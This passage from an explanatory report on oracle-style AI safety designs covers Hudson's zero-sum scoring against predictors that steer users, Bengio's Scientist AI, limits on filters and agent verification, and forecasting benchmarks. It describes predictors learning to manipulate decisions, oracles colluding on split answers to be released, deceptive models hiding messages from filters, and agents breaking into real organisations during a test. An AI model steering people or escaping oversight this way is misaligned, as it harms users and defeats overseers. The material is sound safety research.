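Operators do not always have to state the question, since the list of answers and the reward can define it. If the list names five companies, and the reward is 1 for choosing the one whose shares perform best next week, 0.75 for the second best and so on down to 0, a capable oracle can work out what the operators want. The reward can also depend on the operators' later judgement. To learn which research project deserves funding, they could fund both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle according to how much better they think its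 choice did.

The oracle can still steer events by its choice from the list. Suppose a large company has a 40% chance of having the best-performing shares if the oracle names nobody, and a small one has a 5% chance. Investors buy whatever the oracle names. Being named would raise the large company's chance to 50%, but it would raise the small company's to 80% because a few purchases can move its share price a lot. An oracle that maximizes its chance of being right would therefore name the small company.

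Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after the oracle has given it, which they call "top answer preserving". The question about shares fails this test because the large company would have been the best answer only if no answer were announced. The operators may not know in advance whether a question passes, but the short list limits the damage if it fails. Naming the wrong company could cost investors money, but it could not give anyone instructions for building a weapon.

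Longer answers are harder to make safe. Suppose the operators are confident that any five-bit message is harmless, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they need ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half would be one of 32 safe messages, but the two halves could combine into any of 1,024 messages, and nobody has judged whether those are safe. If neither half can be scored until both are available, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets them both released.

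The risk disappears if the operators can check and reward the first half before they start the second oracle. Engineers looking for a faulty part in a machine could ask which of 32 sections contains the fault, inspect that section, and then ask which of its 32 parts is broken. They could not do this with a ten-bit code that is meaningless until it is complete. Low-bandwidth oracles are therefore best used for questions whose answers people can split into parts and verify one at a time.

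A contest entrant called sandfort proposed combining the two designs. Each oracle would choose from a short list but get a reward only after an erasure. The operators would then rarely need to score anything, so they could run several oracles in sequence and put the answers together, stopping at the first erasure. With a 1% chance of erasure each time, they would get a complete ten-part answer about 90% of the time. Sandfort did not claim that the combination was safer than an ordinary counterfactual oracle.

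### Predictions for each possible action

An answer usually affects an event because somebody acts on it. A user could therefore ask for a separate prediction for each action they might take, for example a patient's chance of survival with surgery and without it. Once the action is specified, the prediction can no longer change it.

But the oracle can still influence which action the user takes, and only the prediction for that action ever gets a score. Hudson illustrates the problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Suppose a charity can run one of two programmes and will choose the one with the higher predicted chance of success. The true chances are 50% for the first programme and 25% for the second. If the oracle reports both honestly, the charity chooses the first, and the expected logarithmic score is:

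0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

If the oracle reports only a 20% chance for the first programme, the charity chooses the second. The oracle's prediction for the second is honest, so its expected score is:

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56

Nobody discovers the lie, because the charity never runs the first programme. The oracle does better because the second programme's failure is easier to predict than the first programme's result. The lie halves the charity's chance of success, yet every prediction the charity can check is perfectly calibrated.

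Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that can give some patients extra care, which reduces their mortality from 90% to 20%. The unit chooses whichever option has the lower predicted mortality.

| Predicted mortality without / with extra care | Option chosen | Actual mortality | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 20% (honest) | Extra care | 20% | −0.50 |
| 90% / 95% (false) | No extra care | 90% | −0.33 |

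Asking for just one prediction would not help. If the unit gives extra care only to patients with a predicted mortality above 70%, and that care reduces their mortality from 90% to 20%, no prediction is correct, because those above 70% are too high and the rest are too low. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, which denies patients the extra care.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike solves this problem for a single predictor when the user always takes the action that looks best. A rule that treated outcomes differently could reward the oracle for good results, such as patients surviving. But to write that rule, the user would have to state how good every possible outcome is, and avoiding that task was part of the appeal of an oracle.

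Hudson discusses another remedy, from Chen and colleagues (2011), in which the user gives every action some chance of being chosen, so any lie might be exposed. This rewards honesty, but the hospital would sometimes have to withhold care it knew to be effective. The user must also know the exact probability of each choice, and if the probabilities of bad actions are tiny, training needs an enormous amount of data.

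### Setting two predictors against each other

Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors. Each one makes a prediction for every action, and then the user acts. Each predictor receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores, so the resulting scores always add up to zero.

A predictor can no longer gain by making the outcome easier to predict, because its competitor would benefit equally. Once the user has chosen an action, the predictor cannot change its competitor's score, and its own part of the score rewards honest predictions as usual.

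The user also needs a way to act on conflicting predictions. Under one of Hudson's rules, the user considers only the most favourable prediction for each action, then takes the action whose prediction is best. The table applies this rule to the charity, with expected scores calculated for this report from the formula.

| Predictor A reports | Predictor B reports | Programme chosen | A's score | B's score |
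|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | The truth | First | 0 | 0 |
| 20% for the first | The truth | First | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| 20% for the first | 20% for the first | Second | 0 | 0 |
| 60% for the second | The truth | Second | −0.25 | +0.25 |

If A alone understates the first programme's chances, the charity follows B's prediction and A loses. If both understate them, the charity makes the wrong choice, but either predictor could gain 0.22 by switching to the truth, so the arrangement is unstable. If A exaggerates the second programme's chances, the charity chooses that programme and the result counts against A.

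Hudson proves that this holds in general. When no predictor can gain by changing its own report, every expected score is zero and the user takes the action they would have chosen knowing the truth. The result also holds if the user follows one predictor chosen at random. It holds if the user averages the predictions too, provided there are two predictors and the user's preferences meet a standard consistency condition.

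Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum rule can provide the incentive. So developers should not expect ordinary training to produce it by accident.

The user must describe the actions in enough detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the predictions may still influence what they order, and a predictor could steer them towards a dish whose effects are easy to predict. More detail means more actions to compare, but the user does not have to compare them one by one. They can divide the actions into two equal groups, ask which group would lead to the better result, and repeat the process with the chosen group, so finding the best of 1,024 actions takes ten comparisons.

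The proof assumes that both predictors have access to the true probabilities. If one has more information than the other, its competitor may be unable to expose a lie, and Hudson identifies this as a problem for further theoretical work. Each predictor must also treat the other's report as fixed. If two copies of one model predicted that they would always agree, they would also predict a score of zero for any report, so the scoring would give them no incentive to report the truth.

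Predictions for actions that the user does not take are less reliable. The scoring never rewards lies about them, and the competitor can improve its score if a lie is large enough, but small errors may go uncorrected. A user who wants to know how the alternatives compare, and not just which is best, can choose at random among the actions they find acceptable. This never requires the user to risk taking a terrible action, as Chen and colleagues' method does.

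### Tests of zero-sum training

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences was more likely to choose actions that the predictions made look good. Hudson let the training algorithm account for how a prediction changed the user's choice, so that a model could learn to steer the user.

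Under ordinary scoring, the models learned to steer. They became more accurate than the other models about the action the user took, but less accurate about the actions as a whole, and the user's results stopped improving early. Steering also reinforced itself, because the worse a model's prediction for an action, the more it gained by keeping the user from choosing it, and the less often training corrected the error.

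Hudson compared two forms of zero-sum training. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy that made identical predictions. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different predictions. With both, accuracy rose for all actions and the user's results kept improving for longer. The advantage over ordinary scoring was statistically significant and remained when Hudson changed the scoring rule, used more than two predictors or trained the models on historical data first.

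In another experiment, Hudson tried to train steering out of models that had already learned it. The version with two different predictions reduced steering faster and further than removing the reward for it, which is roughly what training on historical data would do. The version with identical predictions did no better than removing the reward. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate predictor gains if the user chooses the action on which the two differ.

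These models were tiny and could influence the user only through a choice among eight actions. They could not write persuasive text, tamper with their scores or make agreements with one another. The experiments support the claim that zero-sum scoring removes one particular incentive, but provide little evidence about a language model that explains its predictions to real people. Hudson proposes further tests in more complex settings, preferably with real data.

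## Does training on a fixed record of the world make a predictor safe?

The designs above change how an oracle earns its reward while people are using it. Scientist AI, the most developed current version of the oracle idea, instead trains its predictor on a fixed record of the world, and its developers never adjust the predictor in response to what its answers cause. A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio outlined Scientist AI in 2025, and the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues adds a mathematical argument for its safety. Several of the paper's authors work at LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to develop safer AI.

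Training on a fixed record removes the reward for steering people, but a predictor that would steer people can fit that record just as well as one that would not. Bengio and colleagues therefore also need to show that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that steers people. They set rules for the data, the training and the release of answers, and then argue that dangerous predictors are too rare for training to produce one by accident.

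### Separating claims from facts

The developers of a Scientist AI would first rewrite every source as a statement that is definitely true, to keep the predictor from imitating people who lie, boast or want power. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The developers would record that the company made this claim on a particular date, without judging whether the product is safe.

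This rewriting is called contextualisation. Only direct measurements, the results of completed computations and proven statements enter the record as facts. Everything else is recorded as a "communication act", with its source and date. The same method works for text that is neither true nor false. "Red is the best colour" is recorded as something somebody said, and the developers don't have to decide whether moral claims can be true.

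The predictor then treats the truth of each claim as an unknown to infer. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for a record. If the record is that someone claimed *p*, its proposals must include *p* itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the product has a 50% chance of being safe. The company would call it safe 95% of the time if it were and 80% of the time if it weren't, so the claim raises the probability only to 54%. An independent laboratory passes 90% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones. If it also passes this one, the probability rises to 91%. A user can ask how likely the company is to repeat its claim or how likely the claim is to be true, and should get different answers.

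It is uncertain whether a trained predictor would distinguish what is true from what people would say. Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all the data are communication acts, so the predictor would rarely see a statement confirmed as true. It might learn to treat "*p* is true" as "most people would say *p*". Bengio and colleagues think this unlikely because one fact can explain what many people say in many languages, which is more compact than explaining each statement separately. But a widely shared error is also a compact explanation. Bengio and colleagues treat their view as an assumption to test, for example by asking the same question in both forms or translating it. They also specify what contextualisation must achieve but don't provide a program that does it.

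### Matching the posterior

The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, given the rewritten record and a prior that favours simple explanations. The training objective must reach its minimum only when every answer equals that posterior. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so the predictor approximates it. It can answer in one quick step or average its estimates over several explanations proposed by the Explainer. For a mathematical conjecture, an explanation might be a proof sketch, which could justify more confidence than a quick guess.

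Bengio and colleagues pay special attention to unjustified confidence, such as an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. They prove that, with enough computation, such answers become vanishingly rare on the questions people ask. But the proof assumes that the predictor's answers to those questions converge to the posterior, and the result follows almost immediately from that assumption. The paper gives no practical training method that would achieve this convergence for questions about the whole world.

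### No reward for consequences

Consequence-invariant training must not reward or select a predictor for what its answers cause. This rules out reinforcement learning from human feedback, and also releasing several versions of a predictor and keeping the most accurate. Developers may use observations made after release in a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, but training penalises it only for departing from the posterior, never for bringing about a bad outcome.

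An accurate predictor could still steer events, as a simplified version of an example from the paper shows. A counter moves one step left or right each minute. If the predictor announces a chance between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true chance, so any forecast in that range is correct. The predictor could keep the counter near +10, while staying perfectly calibrated, by announcing 75% whenever the counter is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

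Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariance through symmetry. If two possible futures are interchangeable given the past and the prior, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them alike. Left and right are interchangeable here, so a predictor that gives 75% at −3 must give 25% at +3. The predictor that steers towards +10 breaks this rule because it gives 75% at both positions. A predictor that steers towards zero satisfies the rule, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rule misses this kind of steering, and they do not analyse how many useful symmetries the real world has.

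The formal rule applies to the training process, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors anyway. It does not cover market selection. If customers abandon predictors whose answers lead to results they dislike, the predictors that remain will have been selected for the consequences of their answers, even if every developer followed the rule.

### Withholding harmful answers

Ordinary program code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, surrounds the predictor and filters its answers. People first describe in words an event they want to avoid. The scaffold then uses the predictor to estimate the chance of that event if it releases an answer and if it withholds it, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large.

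The scaffold measures the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.70, so a scaffold with a limit of 0.5 would withhold it. This rule depends on silence being the cautious choice. A doctor waiting for advice during an emergency might be worse off without an answer, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

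Many acceptable answers can also add up to an unacceptable risk. If 500 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, the chance of harm would rise from 1% to about 60%. Because the limit on each answer does not guarantee an acceptable total risk, the safety argument assumes that the scaffold would keep the total acceptable if the predictor matched the posterior exactly.

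Lu and Bengio describe how the same check could supervise an agent. If the agent proposes a software patch, the predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The scaffold compares these estimates with limits set in advance and may refer the decision to a person.

### Choosing among fixed points

For events that forecasts can influence, the scaffold queries the predictor for a conditional probability, such as how likely a bank run would be if the scaffold published a figure of 10%. That query has a single posterior answer, so the predictor never has to find a fixed point, and the scaffold searches for one instead.

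In the newspaper's bank example, the scaffold would find the fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90% and reject the score-maximising prediction of 97.3%. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose among the fixed points by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. If the listed harms include bank failures, the scaffold would publish 10%.

If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can publish the forecast that would land closest to the result. For the manager who has decided to prove every forecast wrong, that forecast is 50%, which is still off by 50 points.

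This arrangement moves the choice of outcome out of the predictor, where it might be hidden, and into code that people can read, but somebody still has to make the choice. The scaffold selects the forecast that saves the bank because of that result, so the whole system is to that extent an agent. If the list of harms leaves out bank failures, the rule may give no basis for choosing 10% over 90%. A counterfactual oracle avoids this choice by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

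### The safety bound

These rules remove the direct incentive to steer, but training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the scaffold would raise the log-odds of the harmful event above a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They compare predictors within a "loss band", a group with nearly the same error on the training objective. Their main theorem states that, at every step of training:

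P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

*R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band at random initialisation, before training. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. Training may move nearly all predictors into low-loss bands, but the dangerous share of each band is still at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell, so the dangerous share of all predictors is too.

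Suppose *R*_shell is one in a billion. This number and the values of *C*_bad in the table are invented.

| *C*_bad | Upper limit on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1, which rules nothing out |

Bengio and colleagues explain why *R*_shell should be small by imagining a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

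Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If one false belief, such as the belief that flattery is harmless, led a predictor to misjudge all 10,000 messages, the dangerous share could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues recognise more generally that their estimate of rarity fails if the harmful errors are among those that predictors can easily make without much increase in training error.

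A very small *R*_shell is reassuring only if *C*_bad is not too large, and the safety argument depends mostly on this assumption. The theorem requires only that *C*_bad be finite. If the dangerous share starts at 10^−20,000, a *C*_bad of 10^20,000 makes the bound useless. Training is very good at finding rare networks, since a random network almost never predicts well. The theorem excludes this effect by comparing predictors with equal error, but training may also favour one way of reaching a given error over another. If it favoured networks that search for the best-scoring answer, for example, the dangerous share could grow enormously without any reward for harm.

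Bengio and colleagues reply that no training signal directly favours the dangerous predictors. Training could favour them only through an accidental link with something that does affect it, such as the size of the adjustments a network receives. They expect the logarithm of *C*_bad to grow with the number of coordinated errors a harmful plan needs, and the corresponding measure of rarity to grow with the number of questions the predictor can answer, which is far larger. The conjecture is plausible, but they have not established it for any specific harm.

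Researchers cannot calculate either factor directly, but they could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar training error. Finding many would refute a claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. They could also test whether the quantities that guide training help identify the dangerous predictors. If they do, *C*_bad may be large.

A simpler result does not use *C*_bad. If training continued until the predictor matched the posterior, the system would be as safe as the posterior with the same scaffold. Real training stops earlier, and the main theorem is meant to cover the predictors produced before that point.

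### What the argument excludes

The safety argument is about hidden aims in a single predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- misuse by people who deliberately apply correct answers to harmful ends
- hostile queries, including text that smuggles in instructions
- agents built on top of the predictor
- several predictors that interact
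- a prior or dataset that somebody has rigged to produce harmful answers

The first exclusion matters partly because the theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimates. Scientists did not discover until the 1970s that CFC refrigerants threaten the ozone layer. A posterior based on everything known in 1930 would therefore have given a low estimate of their harm, and a predictor that recommended them would have counted as safe.

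Contextualisation may give some protection against hostile text, since the predictor would treat "ignore previous instructions" as something a source wrote rather than as a command. Bengio and colleagues leave this for future work. They also claim only partial protection against the problem of latent knowledge, which a model represents internally but may not report.

Because the guarantee excludes agents, it does not cover much of the commercial use, including the supervision of software patches. Lu and Bengio therefore present Scientist AI as one layer of protection among several. They describe tests in which Anthropic's models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the test machines online, and the models broke into three real organisations. An honest predictor given the same false description might also have underestimated the harm.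 Lu and Bengio would add independent checks of the target, limits on network access and monitoring that the agent cannot influence.

### Can a predictor judge another system?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, criticise the use of Scientist AI as a safety judge. They study filters that check a language model's prompts or answers without access to its internal workings. They prove that some models respond to harmful prompts that cannot be told apart from innocent ones by any filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that hide a message quickly but require a long computation to recover it.

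Checking answers has limits too. Under the same assumption, Ball and colleagues prove that for some models and standards of harm, no efficient filter can separate harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They conclude that a stronger Scientist AI could still miss dangerous experiments proposed by a weaker one. They add that in some situations, people can learn how harmful an action is only by carrying it out.

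These theorems show that a perfect filter cannot exist for every model, but they do not show that filters usually fail. The models in the proofs are contrived, and the proof about filtering answers also uses a standard of harm constructed for that proof. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that look artificial can be exploited in practice. In 2016, an attacker stole over 60 million dollars from a program on the Ethereum network through a flaw that people had considered only theoretical. A deceptive model might also hide messages on purpose. Scientist AI could refuse to answer when uncertain, but a filter that cannot tell harmful prompts from innocent ones would have to refuse both.

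Ball and colleagues also ask why anyone would add a judge to a system if the judge has to be just as intelligent, rather than use the judge alone, and why a Scientist AI that is trustworthy by design would need a second one to check it. The 2026 proposal does not cite their paper. One possible answer is that checking a plan often takes less work than finding it, as with a mathematical proof, though Ball and colleagues' theorems show that this is not always true. Another is that companies already have powerful agents and will want to supervise them.

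Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a broader result about agents that can run programs. No algorithm can determine, for every agent and input, whether the agent will run a program that behaves the same way as a given dangerous one. Any method that always gives a verdict must therefore be wrong about some agent. The result assumes that at least one resource, such as memory or running time, is unlimited.

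Real computers have limits, so the question can be answered in principle, but often not in practice. A checker that can only observe an agent's responses may have to try every state of the agent's memory, and a memory of just ten digits can be filled in ten billion ways. Reading the agent's code does not remove the difficulty in the worst case, because the problem is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems.

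Franco and Gershenson also prove that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. One agent may do nothing dangerous until it receives a particular message, which another agent may send. This makes the exclusion of interacting predictors more serious, because companies could not show that a group is safe by certifying each member.

Their results apply less directly to an oracle whose answers go only to people. Franco and Gershenson argue that a chatbot can pass a dangerous program to a human as text, much as an agent passes code to a computer, so checking the text is as impossible as checking the code. The analogy is loose because people don't carry out everything they read.

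Franco and Gershenson do not discuss Scientist AI, and they accept that people may be able to build safe agents. They rule out complete verification, whereas Bengio and colleagues aim for a low probability of harm. But that probability is useful only if it holds for the cases that matter. Franco and Gershenson point out that a definition of safety based on the inputs people are likely to use fails against an attacker who looks for unlikely ones.

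### Cost and competition

A Scientist AI would probably cost more to develop than a conventional assistant built from an existing model. Its developers would have to rewrite the training data and, under the present design, could not start from a language model that had learned to imitate people. Averaging answers over several explanations would take extra computation, as would checking for harm.

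Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor need not be less capable. Rewriting adds information about sources without deleting the original text, so a good enough predictor could in principle still work out the next word. They describe this as a requirement for engineers, and have not tested whether current training methods can meet it.

They also address the worry that a system must act in order to compete. A scaffold around the predictor could search databases, run simulations or order experiments while the predictor itself has no aims. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, training must reward it for better predictions and not for effects on the world. The safety argument would no longer apply if developers trained the predictor itself on the results of its actions. Avoiding such training could put developers at a disadvantage, because companies now use it to improve their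 agents.

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, so it does not measure the cost or the safety gained. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper first test, which is to train an existing language model further on rewritten data with the new objective, then compare its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. A good result would be encouraging but only indirect evidence about the full design, because the tested model would have started out imitating human text, which the full design is meant to avoid.

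## How can an oracle be tested on questions whose answers can be checked?

The safety argument for Scientist AI is about how developers train a predictor, but testers can also question any finished oracle and check its answers. A computer can check a formal proof completely, but few questions outside mathematics have one. Forecasts cover many more subjects, but testers have to wait for the outcomes. They can avoid the wait by asking about past events, though this introduces other errors. They can also check whether an oracle's answers agree with each other, which is quick but misses many mistakes.

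### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, the author writes out the theorem and the argument, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. Readers can therefore rely on a proof that passes even if it came from a deceptive oracle.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI acknowledged that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's report *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). A mathematician checking a manuscript with a Lean proof mainly needs to confirm that the formal theorem means what the manuscript claims, but without one, someone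 has to read the whole argument.

Checking that the theorem means what its author intended still takes care. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a theorem. Dividing by zero also gives zero. A formula that looks right can therefore be much easier to prove than the claim its author had in mind. Developers who reward a model for proofs that pass also reward it for exploiting these mistakes.

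A proof establishes one statement, but not how reliable the next answer will be. Readers also can't calculate the model's error rate from 722 published manuscripts unless OpenAI reveals how many attempts it discarded. Most questions people would ask an oracle can't be fully expressed in formal terms. For example, an engineer can prove that a bridge will carry a load if certain equations hold, but can't prove that the steel matches the drawings.

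### Forecasts that resolve

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *ForecastBench* from questions whose answers nobody knows when forecasters submit their probabilities. Each round has 500 questions. A program generates half of them from public data, such as whether a share price will rise by a certain date. The other half, called market questions, come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or forecast them.

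The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

An average Brier score is a poor measure of how well a forecaster predicts rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a test in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* with 50 even-chance questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions scores 0.125, where lower is better. Another who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the even-chance questions, averages about 0.10. The second forecaster ranks higher, although the first would be more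 useful to anyone who wants an oracle to warn of disasters.

Mistakes in the recorded outcomes also matter most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Paleka and colleagues show that if 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly and true probabilities are spread evenly, even a forecaster who knows every true probability gets a better logarithmic score by keeping its forecasts between about 4% and 96%. The earlier *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* reported errors in 1–5% of the outcomes it found by automated search.

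In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. A comparison with the superforecasters found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.41), which does not establish that they are equally good. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put the gap at 0.017 Brier points and projected parity for November 2026.

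The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and on different questions from the ones newer systems answer. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but says its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss questions do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but these limits of the comparison are real.

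Another concern is that systems may copy market prices, since the benchmark supplies each market question with the site's price from ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated the score a system would get by submitting that price unchanged. Scores are on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where constant forecasts of 50% get 50 and perfect foresight gets 100.

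| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Three-quarters of leaderboard entries did no better than the copier. Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with the price on the day forecasts were due, a harder standard because that price was more accurate than the one they had received. Of these, 442 did significantly worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did better, but neither advantage was statistically significant after correcting for the 527 tests. Most entries therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can forecast without a crowd to rely on.

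Metaculus compares AI systems with people on the same new questions, which its staff write. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. A score of zero would be a draw, and a negative score means the humans won.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
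| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The gap had almost closed by 2026, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer spent less than 150 hours building it. The Cup's entrants may not be the world's best forecasters, and its questions resolve within about four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), in the newsletter Telling the Future, calls such successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", although its writer works with one of the competing AI companies and had no obvious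 reason to play them down.

A forecaster can also win a single contest by gambling. Paleka and colleagues give an example with a hidden coin. If it lands heads, every event in the test has a 2/3 chance of happening, and if tails, a 1/3 chance. An honest forecaster who can't see the coin gives every event a 50% chance. The table shows the expected logarithmic score per question.

| Forecast for every event | Heads | Tails | Average |
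|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

When many questions on a long test depend on one event, such as a presidential election, one of the oracles that gamble on its outcome almost always wins, although honest answers score best on average. Testers can guard against this by repeating the test from different starting dates, so that no single event decides every round.

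These benchmarks leave out much of what people want from an oracle. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one forecasting system, criticizes them for including questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings. Decision-makers more often ask what would happen if they took some action, and several of the oracle designs above depend on answers to such conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Conditional questions are also harder to score, because the result of an action can't be observed if the action is never taken.

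### Why tests on past events mislead

Developers who don't want to wait months for results often run backtests. They ask about events that have already happened and try to limit the system to information from before each event. If information about the answers still reaches the system, this leakage inflates its score. Leakage also inflates results in many scientific studies.

The choice of questions can give answers away. A tester in 2025 might use a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the tester can only have an answer already if she died before then. A model that knows the date of the test can therefore deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for anyone who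 knew when they resolved.

Questions written from old news stories have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the answer is almost certainly yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this dataset, without giving it any news. It reached up to 80% accuracy on questions with four options, where guessing would get 25%, probably by learning how the questions were written.

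Search engines also leak information from after the cutoff date. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned one page with the wrong date, which a filter might catch. It also returned an old article about the Electoral College, which contained no information from after the cutoff but ranked highly because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

A model may also have information from after its developer's stated cutoff date. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. They note that it might have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October. Telling a model to ignore information does not reliably solve the problem. *AI forecasting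 in 2026* (2026), a synthesis by Metaculus, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore information and models that did not have it.

Small leaks can matter because the differences between good forecasters are small. In a backtest, the AIA Forecaster system had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. The system would have this lead if it scored perfectly on 3% of the questions because of leaked answers and only matched the superforecasters on the rest. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, but one forecast can draw on many results, so leaks could affect a larger share of forecasts. They also ran a live test against market prices, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

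Testers can reduce leakage by using only questions about events after a model's public release, and only those whose answers they could have confirmed by now, whatever the outcome. This leaves fewer questions, mostly about the near future, and the supply shrinks as companies release models more often.

Training on past questions creates a related problem. A model that has just learned who won an election can use that result to "predict" who won the primary. Training on the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model practises forecasting only a short way ahead.

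### Checking answers against each other

Suppose an oracle gives event A a 60% chance and, when asked separately, gives "not A" a 50% chance. Someone who trusts both answers would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if A happens, and 50p for one worth £1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost £1.10 and always pay £1, so the buyer loses 10p. The tester therefore knows, without waiting for the outcome, that at least one answer is wrong.

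In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied this idea to models that might outperform people. They found that a very strong chess engine sometimes gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that some sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible because a record stands until somebody beats it.

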